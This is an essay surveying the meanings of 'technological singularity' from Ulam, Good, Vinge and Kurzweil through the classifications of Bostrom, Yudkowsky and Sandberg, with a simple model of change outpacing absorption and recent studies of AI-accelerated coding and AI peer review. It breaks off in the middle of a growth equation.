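# The technological singularity: its different meanings and what each assumes about human capacity and prediction

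## Where the term comes from and how its meanings have been sorted

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when technology, usually through machines more intelligent than people, changes the human situation so much that past experience is no longer a guide to it. The word was first used this way in 1958, in a mathematician's recollections of a dead friend, and it reached a wide public in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Writers have used it to mean a rate of change that people cannot keep up with, a growth curve, machines that build better machines, or a limit on what anyone alive today can foresee. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), counted nine meanings in the literature and complained that writers often conflate them. The distinctions matter because evidence for one of these claims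 may not be evidence for another. For example, a chart of rising computer speeds does not show that a machine could redesign itself, or that its behaviour would be beyond human understanding if it did.

### What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving the way it does elsewhere. The usual example is 1/x at x = 0. The function equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x approaches zero from above. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined, so it is imprecise to say that the function "reaches infinity" there.

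A function can have a singularity without taking large values. The absolute value |x|, whose graph is a V, equals 0 at x = 0, but its slope jumps there from −1 to +1. The tip of the V therefore has no slope, and this loss of smoothness counts as a singularity. An exponential such as 2<sup>t</sup> has no singularity anywhere. However steep it gets, it has a finite value at every finite time, which makes it hard to derive the name from exponential growth.

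The best-known singularities in physics are at the centres of black holes. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that matter which collapses far enough ends up at a point of zero size and infinite density. At such a point, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, an equation "ceases to give physically useful or meaningful results". Most physicists take the infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) draws the general lesson that when a prediction leads to division by zero, new laws or regularities will set in. He thinks predictions of a technological singularity are wrong in the same way, and useful only as a hint that some new kind of knowledge is near.

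The event horizon of a black hole is the surface around its centre from inside which nothing, not even light, can escape. The equations do not fail at the horizon, and a traveller crossing that of a very large black hole would notice nothing special, but an outside observer can receive no information from beyond it. The image therefore has at least three parts that a writer on technology might borrow: a quantity that grows without limit, a theory that breaks down, and a boundary that hides what lies behind it. Different authors borrowed different parts, and one or two borrowed several.

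### From Ulam to Kurzweil

In May 1958 the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and the way people live were changing ever faster. He wrote that this acceleration seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living in the way they were used to.

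Ulam's sentence is the only evidence for von Neumann's view, and it is second-hand. "Essential singularity" is a technical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number (e<sup>1/z</sup> has one at z = 0). Both men knew the term, but nothing in Ulam's sentence suggests that either meant anything so exact. Ulam uses it only to describe a break, a point after which an existing way of carrying on no longer holds. He attributes the break to acceleration in general and does not mention intelligent machines.

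The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines to the idea in 1965, though he did not use the word "singularity". He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good was describing a chain reaction, and he did not draw on the singularities of mathematical functions or black holes.

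Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put the two together. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry excerpts a 2001 interview in which he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column, he wrote that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The physics is slightly off, because the property Vinge wants, that nobody can see in, belongs to a black hole's horizon rather than its centre.

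Ten years later he made the case at length in a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of that talk, describes "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and says he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. This is the essay most later writers cite, and much of the confusion about the term starts here because the essay contains nearly every meaning of the word. It opens with the acceleration of technological progress, then gives the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the cause of the coming change. It goes on to describe those intelligences creating still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales, and science-fiction writers facing "an opaque wall across the future".

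Vinge thought von Neumann had been talking about "normal progress". For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was superhuman intellect, without which people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

In 1998, when a correspondent objected to the name "singularity", Vinge agreed that its greatest weakness was to imply that "something is going infinite, which I certainly did not mean". He had taken the metaphor from general relativity, and he liked the idea of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over. In the notes for a later talk, Vinge (2005) said he took from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, and from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what comes beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Of the examples above, his singularity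 is closer to the tip of the V than to 1/x at zero.

Kurzweil borrowed more of the image than anyone else, but qualified nearly all of it. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) starts from the mathematical meaning, a value beyond any limit, but concedes that his Singularity "does not achieve infinite levels of computation, memory, or any other measurable attribute". He estimates that the whole universe could support intelligence running at about 10<sup>90</sup> calculations per second, against 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> for one human brain. He then compares the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon, because people with such brains will find it hard to see what a civilisation running at 10<sup>60</sup> calculations per second, his figure for 2099, would think or do. But physicists have learned a great deal about black holes without entering one, and many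 believe that the faint glow black holes give off, Hawking radiation, carries coded information about the inside. Kurzweil argues that present-day thinking can likewise yield real insights into life after the Singularity. He therefore keeps the horizon, which was the whole point of the comparison for Vinge in 1983, but thinks we can see partly past it.

The disclaimers have not had much effect. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a discussion of Kurzweil's ideas, still explains the name by comparing the rate of progress to a function that has "shot off toward infinity". Sandberg regretted this association in particular, because it lets critics dismiss every version of the idea as unphysical. The objection holds against anyone who predicts an actual infinity, but Vinge and Kurzweil did not predict one.

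### Three attempts to sort the meanings

By 1998 the term was ambiguous enough that the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

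One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separated three things that "the singularity" might refer to. The first was verticality, meaning technological development so fast that its curve is almost vertical. The second was superintelligence, the creation of minds beyond the human level. The third was unpredictability, which he read as the very strong claim that we cannot have any useful knowledge of the world afterwards. Bostrom wrote that Vinge seemed to believe all three, but asked which of them belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third failed, he wondered whether there would have been no singularity, or one whose nature Vinge had misunderstood. Bostrom granted that the question was purely verbal, but wanted an answer so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

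Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called verticality a plausible side effect. Hanson was not satisfied. In the email discussion, which survives as a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he gave up on his plan and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little harsh, since Vinge did say in his second point what kind of change to expect. But Hanson was right that the definition no longer included Vinge's dramatic views on timing and speed, which many people on the list had come to argue about.

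Nine years later Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence and another of the thirteen, proposed a second division into three schools, each with a moderate core claim and a strong one.

The Accelerating Change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The Event Horizon school, which is Vinge's, holds that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being as smart as that mind. The Intelligence Explosion school, which is Good's and Yudkowsky's own, holds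 that technology able to improve intelligence creates a feedback loop, because intelligence produces technology. Its strong claim adds that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction until it has produced minds vastly more powerful than human ones.

Yudkowsky's best observation is that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim by making any forecast at all. The same forecast contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because under that claim progress would have left the old curve long before 2099.

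Sandberg's list of 2010 is longer because he was collecting usages, whether or not an argument stood behind them:

- A. Accelerating change: exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change in step.
- B. Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of the next.
- C. Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
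- D. Emergence of superintelligence: the creation of smarter-than-human minds, by whatever route.
- E. Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge.
- F. Phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation, for instance from humans to their successors.
- G. Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings growing payoffs and growing instability, and ends in a crisis.
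- H. Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow.
- I. Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date.

Sandberg estimates that few people, if any, find the last of these meanings plausible. The inflexion point differs from the others because it defines the singularity as the end of acceleration. Yudkowsky had already refused to count it as a school of thought because he considered it a definition without an argument, and he could not see why the moment was interesting apart from the definition.

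Sandberg listed nine meanings and reduced them to three major groupings: accelerating change, prediction horizon, and intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. These are close to Bostrom's three and to Yudkowsky's. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence for the division because Sandberg cites both of the others and all three men had taken part in Hanson's exchange. A stronger reason to accept the division is that one claim can be true without another. Growth can be very fast without a new kind of mind causing it, and such a mind might turn out to be quite predictable.

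Still, the categories do not match exactly. Bostrom's "superintelligence" requires only that such minds exist, while Yudkowsky's third school also assumes that they arise through a loop of self-improvement. A laboratory could in principle build a superintelligent machine that failed to improve itself, and Bostrom's second claim would then be true without an intelligence explosion. Sandberg lists the two ideas separately, as C and D.

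A more recent scheme comes from *Against the singularity hypothesis* by the philosopher David Thorstad, who builds on a 2012 analysis by Eden and colleagues. He gives any singularity hypothesis three components: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad uses the general intelligence of artificial agents as the quantity, but economic output or computing power would work equally well, which makes the scheme useful for comparing claims about growth. It is less useful for Vinge, whose main concern was what people can know about the time after the discontinuity.

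### Four senses, and two questions for each

None of the three classifications has a separate category for one common usage, in which technological change overwhelms people. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*, a character explains the Singularity as a time when change is "so great that the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". *Technological singularity* (Sheposh, 2024), a reference article, similarly says that accelerating technology will "one day overwhelm human civilization". The classifications treat this usage as part of acceleration, but acceleration describes only technology, while whether people are overwhelmed also depends on how fast they learn and organise. Rapidly accelerating change need not overwhelm people who adapt as quickly, and even a steady rate of change could overwhelm a society that adapts slowly. Separating the two gives four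 senses.

In the *pace sense*, the singularity is the point where technology changes faster than people can understand, absorb or govern it. In the *growth sense*, it is the result of exponential or faster growth in technology or the economy. In the *explosion sense*, it is a feedback loop in which intelligent systems build more intelligent ones. In the *prediction sense*, it is a threshold beyond which people today cannot foresee what happens.

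| Sense | Bostrom (1998) | Yudkowsky | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | no separate entry; nearest is verticality | no separate entry; nearest is Accelerating Change | no separate entry; nearest is A |
| Growth | verticality | Accelerating Change | A, B, H, I |
| Explosion | superintelligence, without the loop | Intelligence Explosion | C, with D as its outcome |
| Prediction | unpredictability | Event Horizon | E |

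Sandberg's phase transition and complexity disaster fit none of the four well. Each describes a kind of upheaval that might accompany any of them.

Superintelligence, a separate term not included in the table, means a mind that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, similarly writes of "general intellectual capabilities far outstripping those of humans". A chess program, however strong, does not qualify because its ability is not general. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to far surpass humans in every intellectual activity, which is a stricter test than "nearly all". A superintelligence need not be a computer. Vinge listed four routes in 1993: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the brain. The last two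 are forms of what he called intelligence amplification, the raising of human mental ability with tools, interfaces or biology. He also distinguished a human-level mind that runs very fast ("weak superhumanity") from one that is better in kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a speeded-up dog's thinking would add up to one human insight.

The senses of "singularity" differ widely in what they assume humans can do and what they assume anyone can foresee. On foresight, Kurzweil and the strong form of Vinge's thesis are nearly opposite, because Kurzweil needs trends regular enough to support figures for the year 2099 and the strong thesis rules such figures out. On human capacity, the answer depends on who counts as human. Vinge hoped in 2005 that intelligence amplification might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. If people with amplified minds count as human, humanity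 could keep up with a change that outran everyone alive today.

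## The singularity as change too fast for people to keep up with

A singularity in the pace sense requires only that technology change faster than people can understand, absorb or govern it. It doesn't require a superhuman mind or a quantity that becomes infinite.

Vinge kept this idea apart from his own. In the notes for his 2005 talk, he lists the notion that progress may become "incomprehensibly complex and rapid", citing Ulam's tribute, with fire, agriculture and the printing press as things to compare with the Singularity. The glut of unabsorbed riches he described in 1993 is part of a future in which his Singularity does not happen. Someone who uses the word in the pace sense can call that glut the singularity.

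### Understanding, absorption and governance

Understanding a technology means knowing how it works well enough to predict what it will do and fix it when it fails. Absorbing it means doing the learning, testing, regulation and reorganisation needed to use it effectively. Governing it means deciding which uses to allow and enforcing the decision. People can fall behind in one of these and keep up in another. Few drivers can explain how a gearbox works, yet drivers, garages and road builders absorbed the car, and legislators who knew no more about engines than drivers did wrote traffic law.

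It also matters who falls behind, since "people" can mean one person, an institution such as a company or a court, or humanity as a whole. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| | One person | An institution | Humanity as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A doctor cannot read all the new papers in her field | A bank runs software that nobody on its staff can explain | Nobody anywhere can explain how a machine works |
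| Absorption | A clerk's skills go out of date before he has learned the new system | A hospital buys equipment and never fits it into its routines | Useful inventions lie idle in every country |
| Governance | A parent cannot set sensible rules for a child's phone | An agency's rules describe products that have left the market | No state or alliance can restrain a technology in time |

If the singularity means a break in human history, humanity as a whole has to fall behind, or at least the institutions most people depend on. One person's failure to keep up is not enough, because some people have fallen behind every year since the power loom.

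*Future Shock* (1970), by the American writer Alvin Toffler, is the best-known book about change that comes too fast, and it is about individuals. Toffler used the title phrase for the stress and disorientation of people who meet too much change in too short a time. He modelled it on the culture shock of travellers, who, unlike people with future shock, can go home. A person can suffer from future shock even in a society whose hospitals, companies and courts are coping well.

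Legal scholars have focused on institutions. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the "pacing problem", the tendency of law and ethics to lag behind technology. Gary Marchant, a law professor, argues that technology is developing faster and faster while the law is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are deadlocked, agencies struggle to revise their rules and courts take years. He expects outdated rules in some fields and no real oversight in others.

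In his introduction to the book, Andrew Askland uses privacy law to explain how the lag arises. Lawmakers write a rule for current products, companies change the products, and the rule's wording no longer covers what the companies do. Askland adds that judges and legislators have to fit principles to facts, which they cannot do well if they misunderstand the facts.

Institutions may also lag behind technology because they are unwilling to act. Peter French's foreword begins with the Luddites, English weavers who destroyed 1,100 textile machines in about three months from November 1811. They said they opposed only "machinery hurtful to commonality". French writes that the institutions which should look after the common good have been "unable or unwilling" to match the pace of technology ever since. Parliament took only a few months to make machine-breaking punishable by death, so it could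 plainly act fast, and it acted for the mill owners. The time between an invention and the first law about it does not show whether lawmakers were unable to keep up or unwilling to.

Slow law also affects industries differently. Where a company needs permission before it can sell, as with new medicines, a slow regulator delays the technology, and that delay is part of absorption. But the public gets a product before there are rules for it if the company can sell without permission, as with most software.

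### The argument and a simple model

The argument for a singularity in the pace sense has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Innovations arrive ever faster.
2. People's ability to learn, adapt and decide speeds up more slowly.
3. Nothing else makes up the difference.
4. So a gap opens between what arrives and what people can absorb, and it keeps widening.

An illustration with invented numbers shows when the gap would open. Suppose the yearly number of innovations grows at a rate g, society's capacity to absorb them grows at a rate h, and capacity starts at twice the number of arrivals. After t years of continuous growth, arrivals have increased by a factor of e<sup>gt</sup> and capacity by a factor of e<sup>ht</sup>. Arrivals catch up with capacity when e<sup>gt</sup> = 2e<sup>ht</sup>. Solving for t gives

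t = ln 2 / (g − h),

where ln 2 is about 0.69.

| Growth of arrivals (g) | Growth of capacity (h) | Years until arrivals overtake capacity | Share of arrivals that people can absorb ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3% | 17 | 67% |
| 35% | 3% | 2 | 4% |
| 0% | −2% | 35 | 82% |
| 3% | 3% | never | all |

Only the difference between the two rates matters, so the crossing never comes if h is at least as large as g. In the third row, arrivals of new technology stay constant, but people still fall behind because capacity shrinks by 2% a year. If Marchant is right that the law is slowing down, governance may resemble this case. A large head start helps less than one might expect. If arrivals grow by 35% a year and capacity by 3%, a society that starts with ten times the capacity it needs lasts 7 years, compared with 2 years for one that starts with twice what it needs.

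Both curves are ordinary exponentials, finite and smooth at every date, including where they cross. The technology curve alone does not show where the crossing is, so a growth curve by itself, however steep, cannot establish a singularity in the pace sense.

The model counts innovations and absorption in the same unit, which is an obvious weakness. A new bottle cap and a new kind of computer each count as one arrival, though the first needs no absorbing and the second may take decades to absorb. It also treats arrivals and capacity as independent, which is doubtful.

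### The backlog of unused ideas

The first premise leaves unclear whether an innovation "arrives" when someone invents it or when people start to use it. A short exchange in the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues depends on this distinction. Hal Finney suggested that new ideas would come out of the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. The result might be "social shear", with some people pushing forward as fast as they can, others hanging back, and others trying to hold society together. Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this. He said that there had always been many more ideas than people could implement, and that the rate at which society absorbs changes "has long been a limiting factor".

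If Hanson is right, the model is wrong to start with capacity at twice the number of arrivals, because arrivals overtook capacity long ago. Nobody noticed a singularity then, since an idea changes no one's life until somebody puts it to use, and society as a whole therefore cannot experience change faster than it absorbs it. The backlog could grow forever, and the only loss would be missed opportunities.

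But this treats society as a single user of technology. A mill owner who installs a power loom has absorbed it, but the hand weaver in the next village has to live with the result even if he has absorbed nothing. Finney's shear describes this better than a backlog does. Another member of the list, Michael Lorrey, expected that anyone more than a certain number of software generations behind the leaders would be obsolete in career and culture. In this version of the pace sense, the important gap is between people who absorb technology quickly and people who don't, and it can become unbearable for the second group while society's average looks healthy.

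The size of that gap depends on how fast new technology spreads. Sandberg, in his comment on Vinge that year, reasoned that if technology builds on itself faster than knowledge of it spreads, differences between groups will grow. He then found from adoption curves that newer inventions had been spreading faster than older ones. In the 1980s almost nobody but the rich owned a mobile phone in Sweden, where people nicknamed it the "yuppie's teddy bear". By 1998 so many Swedes had one that you could no longer tell anything about a person from it. The faster spread is limited evidence that h is rising, because buying a phone is the easy part of absorbing the technology, and an adoption curve does not show whether schools, employers and courts adjusted as quickly.

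The other doubt about the model is whether innovations would keep arriving ever faster if people stopped absorbing them. In 2005 Vinge proposed, as a form of Murphy's Law, that the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do. The symptoms he listed included failing software projects, weak demand for new hardware, and software too poor to support research into radically different machines. Engineers who could not make use of current machines would be unable to design the next generation, so g would fall towards h and the gap would stop widening. The pace argument therefore requires a source of innovations that does not depend on people absorbing the earlier ones.

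### Individuals, groups and amplified minds

The second premise is that people speed up more slowly than technology. This seems a safe assumption for a single unaided person. Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's commentators in 1998, thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had no working model of the society and technology around them. He expected a future with more and cleverer people and machines to look about as confusing to them as the present did. He may well have been right, but if so, the individual version of the pace sense is no use as a forecast, because the event has already happened to most people.

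Groups can keep up with faster change than individuals can. Damien Sullivan wrote on the email list that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, but companies build both. He thought that language, writing, money and law had already let people form organisations with superhuman abilities, and that in this respect the Singularity was over or in progress. Hanson went further in his own 1998 critique. He granted that one person can perhaps cope with only so much complexity, but denied that any such limit applies to humanity as a whole.

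That is too strong, since a group understands a complicated thing by dividing it up, and dividing it up has drawbacks. The economist Benjamin Jones studied them in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), using American patent records. Over the last decades of the twentieth century, inventors became older at their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work in large teams. Jones's explanation is that knowledge accumulates, so each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. His findings support Hanson to the extent that the teams kept inventing. They also show that dividing up the work gets harder over time, as people spend more of their working lives in training and depend on more colleagues to complete a piece of work.

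The burden of knowledge does not straightforwardly support the pace argument, though. If researchers need longer to reach the frontier, they will also advance it more slowly, so the burden holds back g as well as h. The two diverge only if something other than people does a large part of the inventing.

Vinge hoped that technology would raise human capacity directly. In 1993 he thought that intelligence amplification was already under way, mostly unrecognised, and that a person with a Ph.D. and a good computer could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He suggested networks that would make a team more effective than its members, and decision systems in which users guide the program as much as they get information from it. He also hoped that researchers with amplified intelligence might keep up, and added in 2005 that the internet could let very large numbers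 of thoughtful people follow what was going on. He admitted that amplification might not slow the transition, and might only mean that somebody was exercising some thought and control while it happened.

The crossing model shows why he was right to be cautious. A tool that helps researchers understand new technology also helps them invent it. If amplification adds five percentage points to both g and h, the crossing still comes in the same year. Amplification postpones the crossing only if it helps the people who test, teach, regulate and reorganise more than it helps the people who invent.

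Amplification could also increase the shear. Vinge wrote in 1993 that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans have inherited violent tendencies from millions of years of evolution, so machines designed from scratch might be safer to give superhuman power to. Vinge accepted the objection and recommended that amplification research be public, since nobody can ban secret military work on it, and that as many people as possible share the benefits.

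### What happened when AI sped up the writing of code

Programming offers a current test because AI tools have made one stage of the work much faster than the others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally inspects before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Because developers adopted AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each adopter's output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

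Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself had little effect. Developers' output rose about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they continued to use it, doubling after about nine months. AI accounted for only part of this rise. The researchers' main estimate is that by April 2026 it had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase, because two other statistical methods gave smaller and weaker effects. In codebases started before 2022, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

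So absorbing the tools took most of a year, even though the company wanted them and put no limit on their use. Reviewing the code was the more serious difficulty. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. A company that began with twice the reviewing capacity it needed, as in the crossing model, would have had none to spare after little more than a year.

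The company kept the queue from growing by turning to automated review, which covered about 19% of pull requests at the start and 84% by the end. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

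Code quality did not visibly collapse. A slightly smaller share of pull requests undid earlier changes, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. They also regard the company as close to a best case, and its gain as an upper bound rather than an average for the industry. Still, the study shows that a company can absorb code without understanding it. This one merged and shipped the extra code, but its engineers looked closely at a much smaller share.

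Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether the extra code reached people who might use it. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. Because so many developers now use AI privately, they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. The table gives the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

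| Stage of production | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about seventeen times as much code and released 30% more software. The economists explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as review and design, much of which is still human. They estimate that this output and effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code cannot replace human effort at all, and one above 1 would mean that it can largely replace it.

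With a value this low, even unlimited code has a limited effect. If human effort stays fixed, unlimited code multiplies output at the next stage by only (1 − θ)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>, where θ is the percentage by which that output initially rises for each extra 1% of code. For σ = 0.25, the exponent is −1/3. If θ were 0.5, to take an invented example, unlimited code would increase the next stage's output by 26%.

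Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications had generally risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months had not increased on any of the four. Either the additional applications are poor or users need time to discover them, but the data don't show which. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, and they left out software that companies write for their own use. They also caution that AI is further advanced in software than in other fields, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

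These results favour Hanson's side of the 1998 exchange. Far more code was written, but because slow human stages lay between the code and the public, users were offered only somewhat more software and used no more of it. These stages limit the benefits of AI, but they also protect people from rapid change.

Both studies show that a very large acceleration in one stage can leave the whole process only a little faster, and that the slow stage is where humans check the work. Neither comes close to showing a threshold, which would require a backlog that keeps growing across many kinds of work despite everything people do to reduce it. He and colleagues observed a queue at one stage in one company, which reorganised within months. Demirer and colleagues compared developers with and without AI, but did not track how quickly inventions are made and absorbed over the years.

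### Whether machines can do the checking

The third premise, that nothing else makes up the difference, is the weakest if machines can also take over the slow stages. In the software company, they partly did. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects the same in science. He argues that one author with AI can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a round of reviewing, and he thinks AI will eventually both write and review papers. He proposes that human reviewers mostly ignore the prose, since good prose no longer shows that anyone worked hard. He gives no measurements to support his argument or forecast.

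After the AI conference AAAI-26 tried out machine reviews, the organisers surveyed authors and committee members. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that about 54% found the AI reviews useful, but 49% agreed that they overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. These are opinions, and an author's opinion of a review may depend on whether it was favourable.

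*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a closer test, in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* group of journals. Of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers made, 82% were correct. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46% of the human panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage about 21% of the time, compared with roughly 3% for two humans.

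A journal or a company can clear any queue by adding machine reviewers, almost without limit. But if the reviewers tend to notice the same things, they probably tend to miss the same things too, and the hundredth may find little that the first three did not. Machines can therefore speed up absorption more than they increase independent scrutiny, and they restore human understanding only if somebody reads what they write.

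## The singularity as accelerating growth

In the growth sense, a singularity requires only exponential or faster growth, whether or not people keep up with it. Supporters of this view argue mainly from curves drawn through past data, so they need to choose the right curve and give a reason to expect it to continue.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known reason comes from Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. His argument runs as follows:

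1. An evolutionary process uses the methods it produced at one stage to create the next. Engineers, for example, design new computers with the help of existing ones.
2. Better methods produce the next improvement faster, so the rate of progress grows exponentially.
3. A process that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money and people, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.
4. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, improves quickly and then slows as it nears its limits. Its progress follows an S-shaped curve.
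5. When one method slows down, another takes over, and the chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth.

Kurzweil applies this to biological evolution as well, and treats technology as its continuation. His main evidence is the computing speed that $1,000 could buy, which he plotted for 49 machines across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

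The argument assumes that the trend is regular enough to extrapolate even though individual inventions are unpredictable. Nobody in 1910 could have described the transistor, but Kurzweil thinks someone with the right graph could have estimated how much computing a dollar would buy in 1960. He admits it is remarkable that chaotic competition produces such smooth curves. An insurance company relies on a similar regularity when it predicts how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. But the company averages over thousands of mostly independent fires, while Kurzweil's computing curve passes through only four changes of technology, and no statistical law requires a fifth to come on time.

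He gets his dates by extending the curve. He puts the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. By his formula, $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. One cent would buy the same amounts around 2037 and 2059. At this rate of growth, an error by a factor of 100 in the estimate for the brain would move the 2023 date by only about six years.

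The 2023 forecast was too early. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading graphics card of that year, cost about $1,600 and could do roughly 80 trillion standard calculations per second. Kurzweil's figure was several hundred times higher per dollar. The gap is smaller, but remains, if we count the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use.

Kurzweil's more famous dates are 2029 and 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold "by merging with the intelligence we have created". He calls this event the Singularity. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

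Kurzweil's argument depends on people merging with their machines. He grants that "unenhanced humans" will be unable to think fast enough to follow events. If all scientists were unenhanced, their fixed speed of thought would eventually hold progress back. He expects the merger to make human capacity grow along with technology. Most of civilisation's intelligence would be nonbiological by the end of the century, but he would still call the civilisation human. In the crossing model of the pace sense, h would rise with g, at least for people willing and able to merge. For everyone else, he expects superhuman minds to act as servants, which is a hope about how those minds will behave and does not follow from any growth curve.

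### Which curves reach infinity

A simple equation separates the kinds of growth:

X' = aX<sup>φ</sup>

Here X is the thing that grows, such as knowledge or output, X' is the speed at which it grows, and a is a positive constant. The exponent φ measures how strongly the existing amount helps to produce more. If φ = 1, doubling X also doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, doubling X more than doubles the speed, and X becomes infinite after a time

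T = 1 / [a(φ − 1)X<sub>0</sub><sup>φ−1</sup>],

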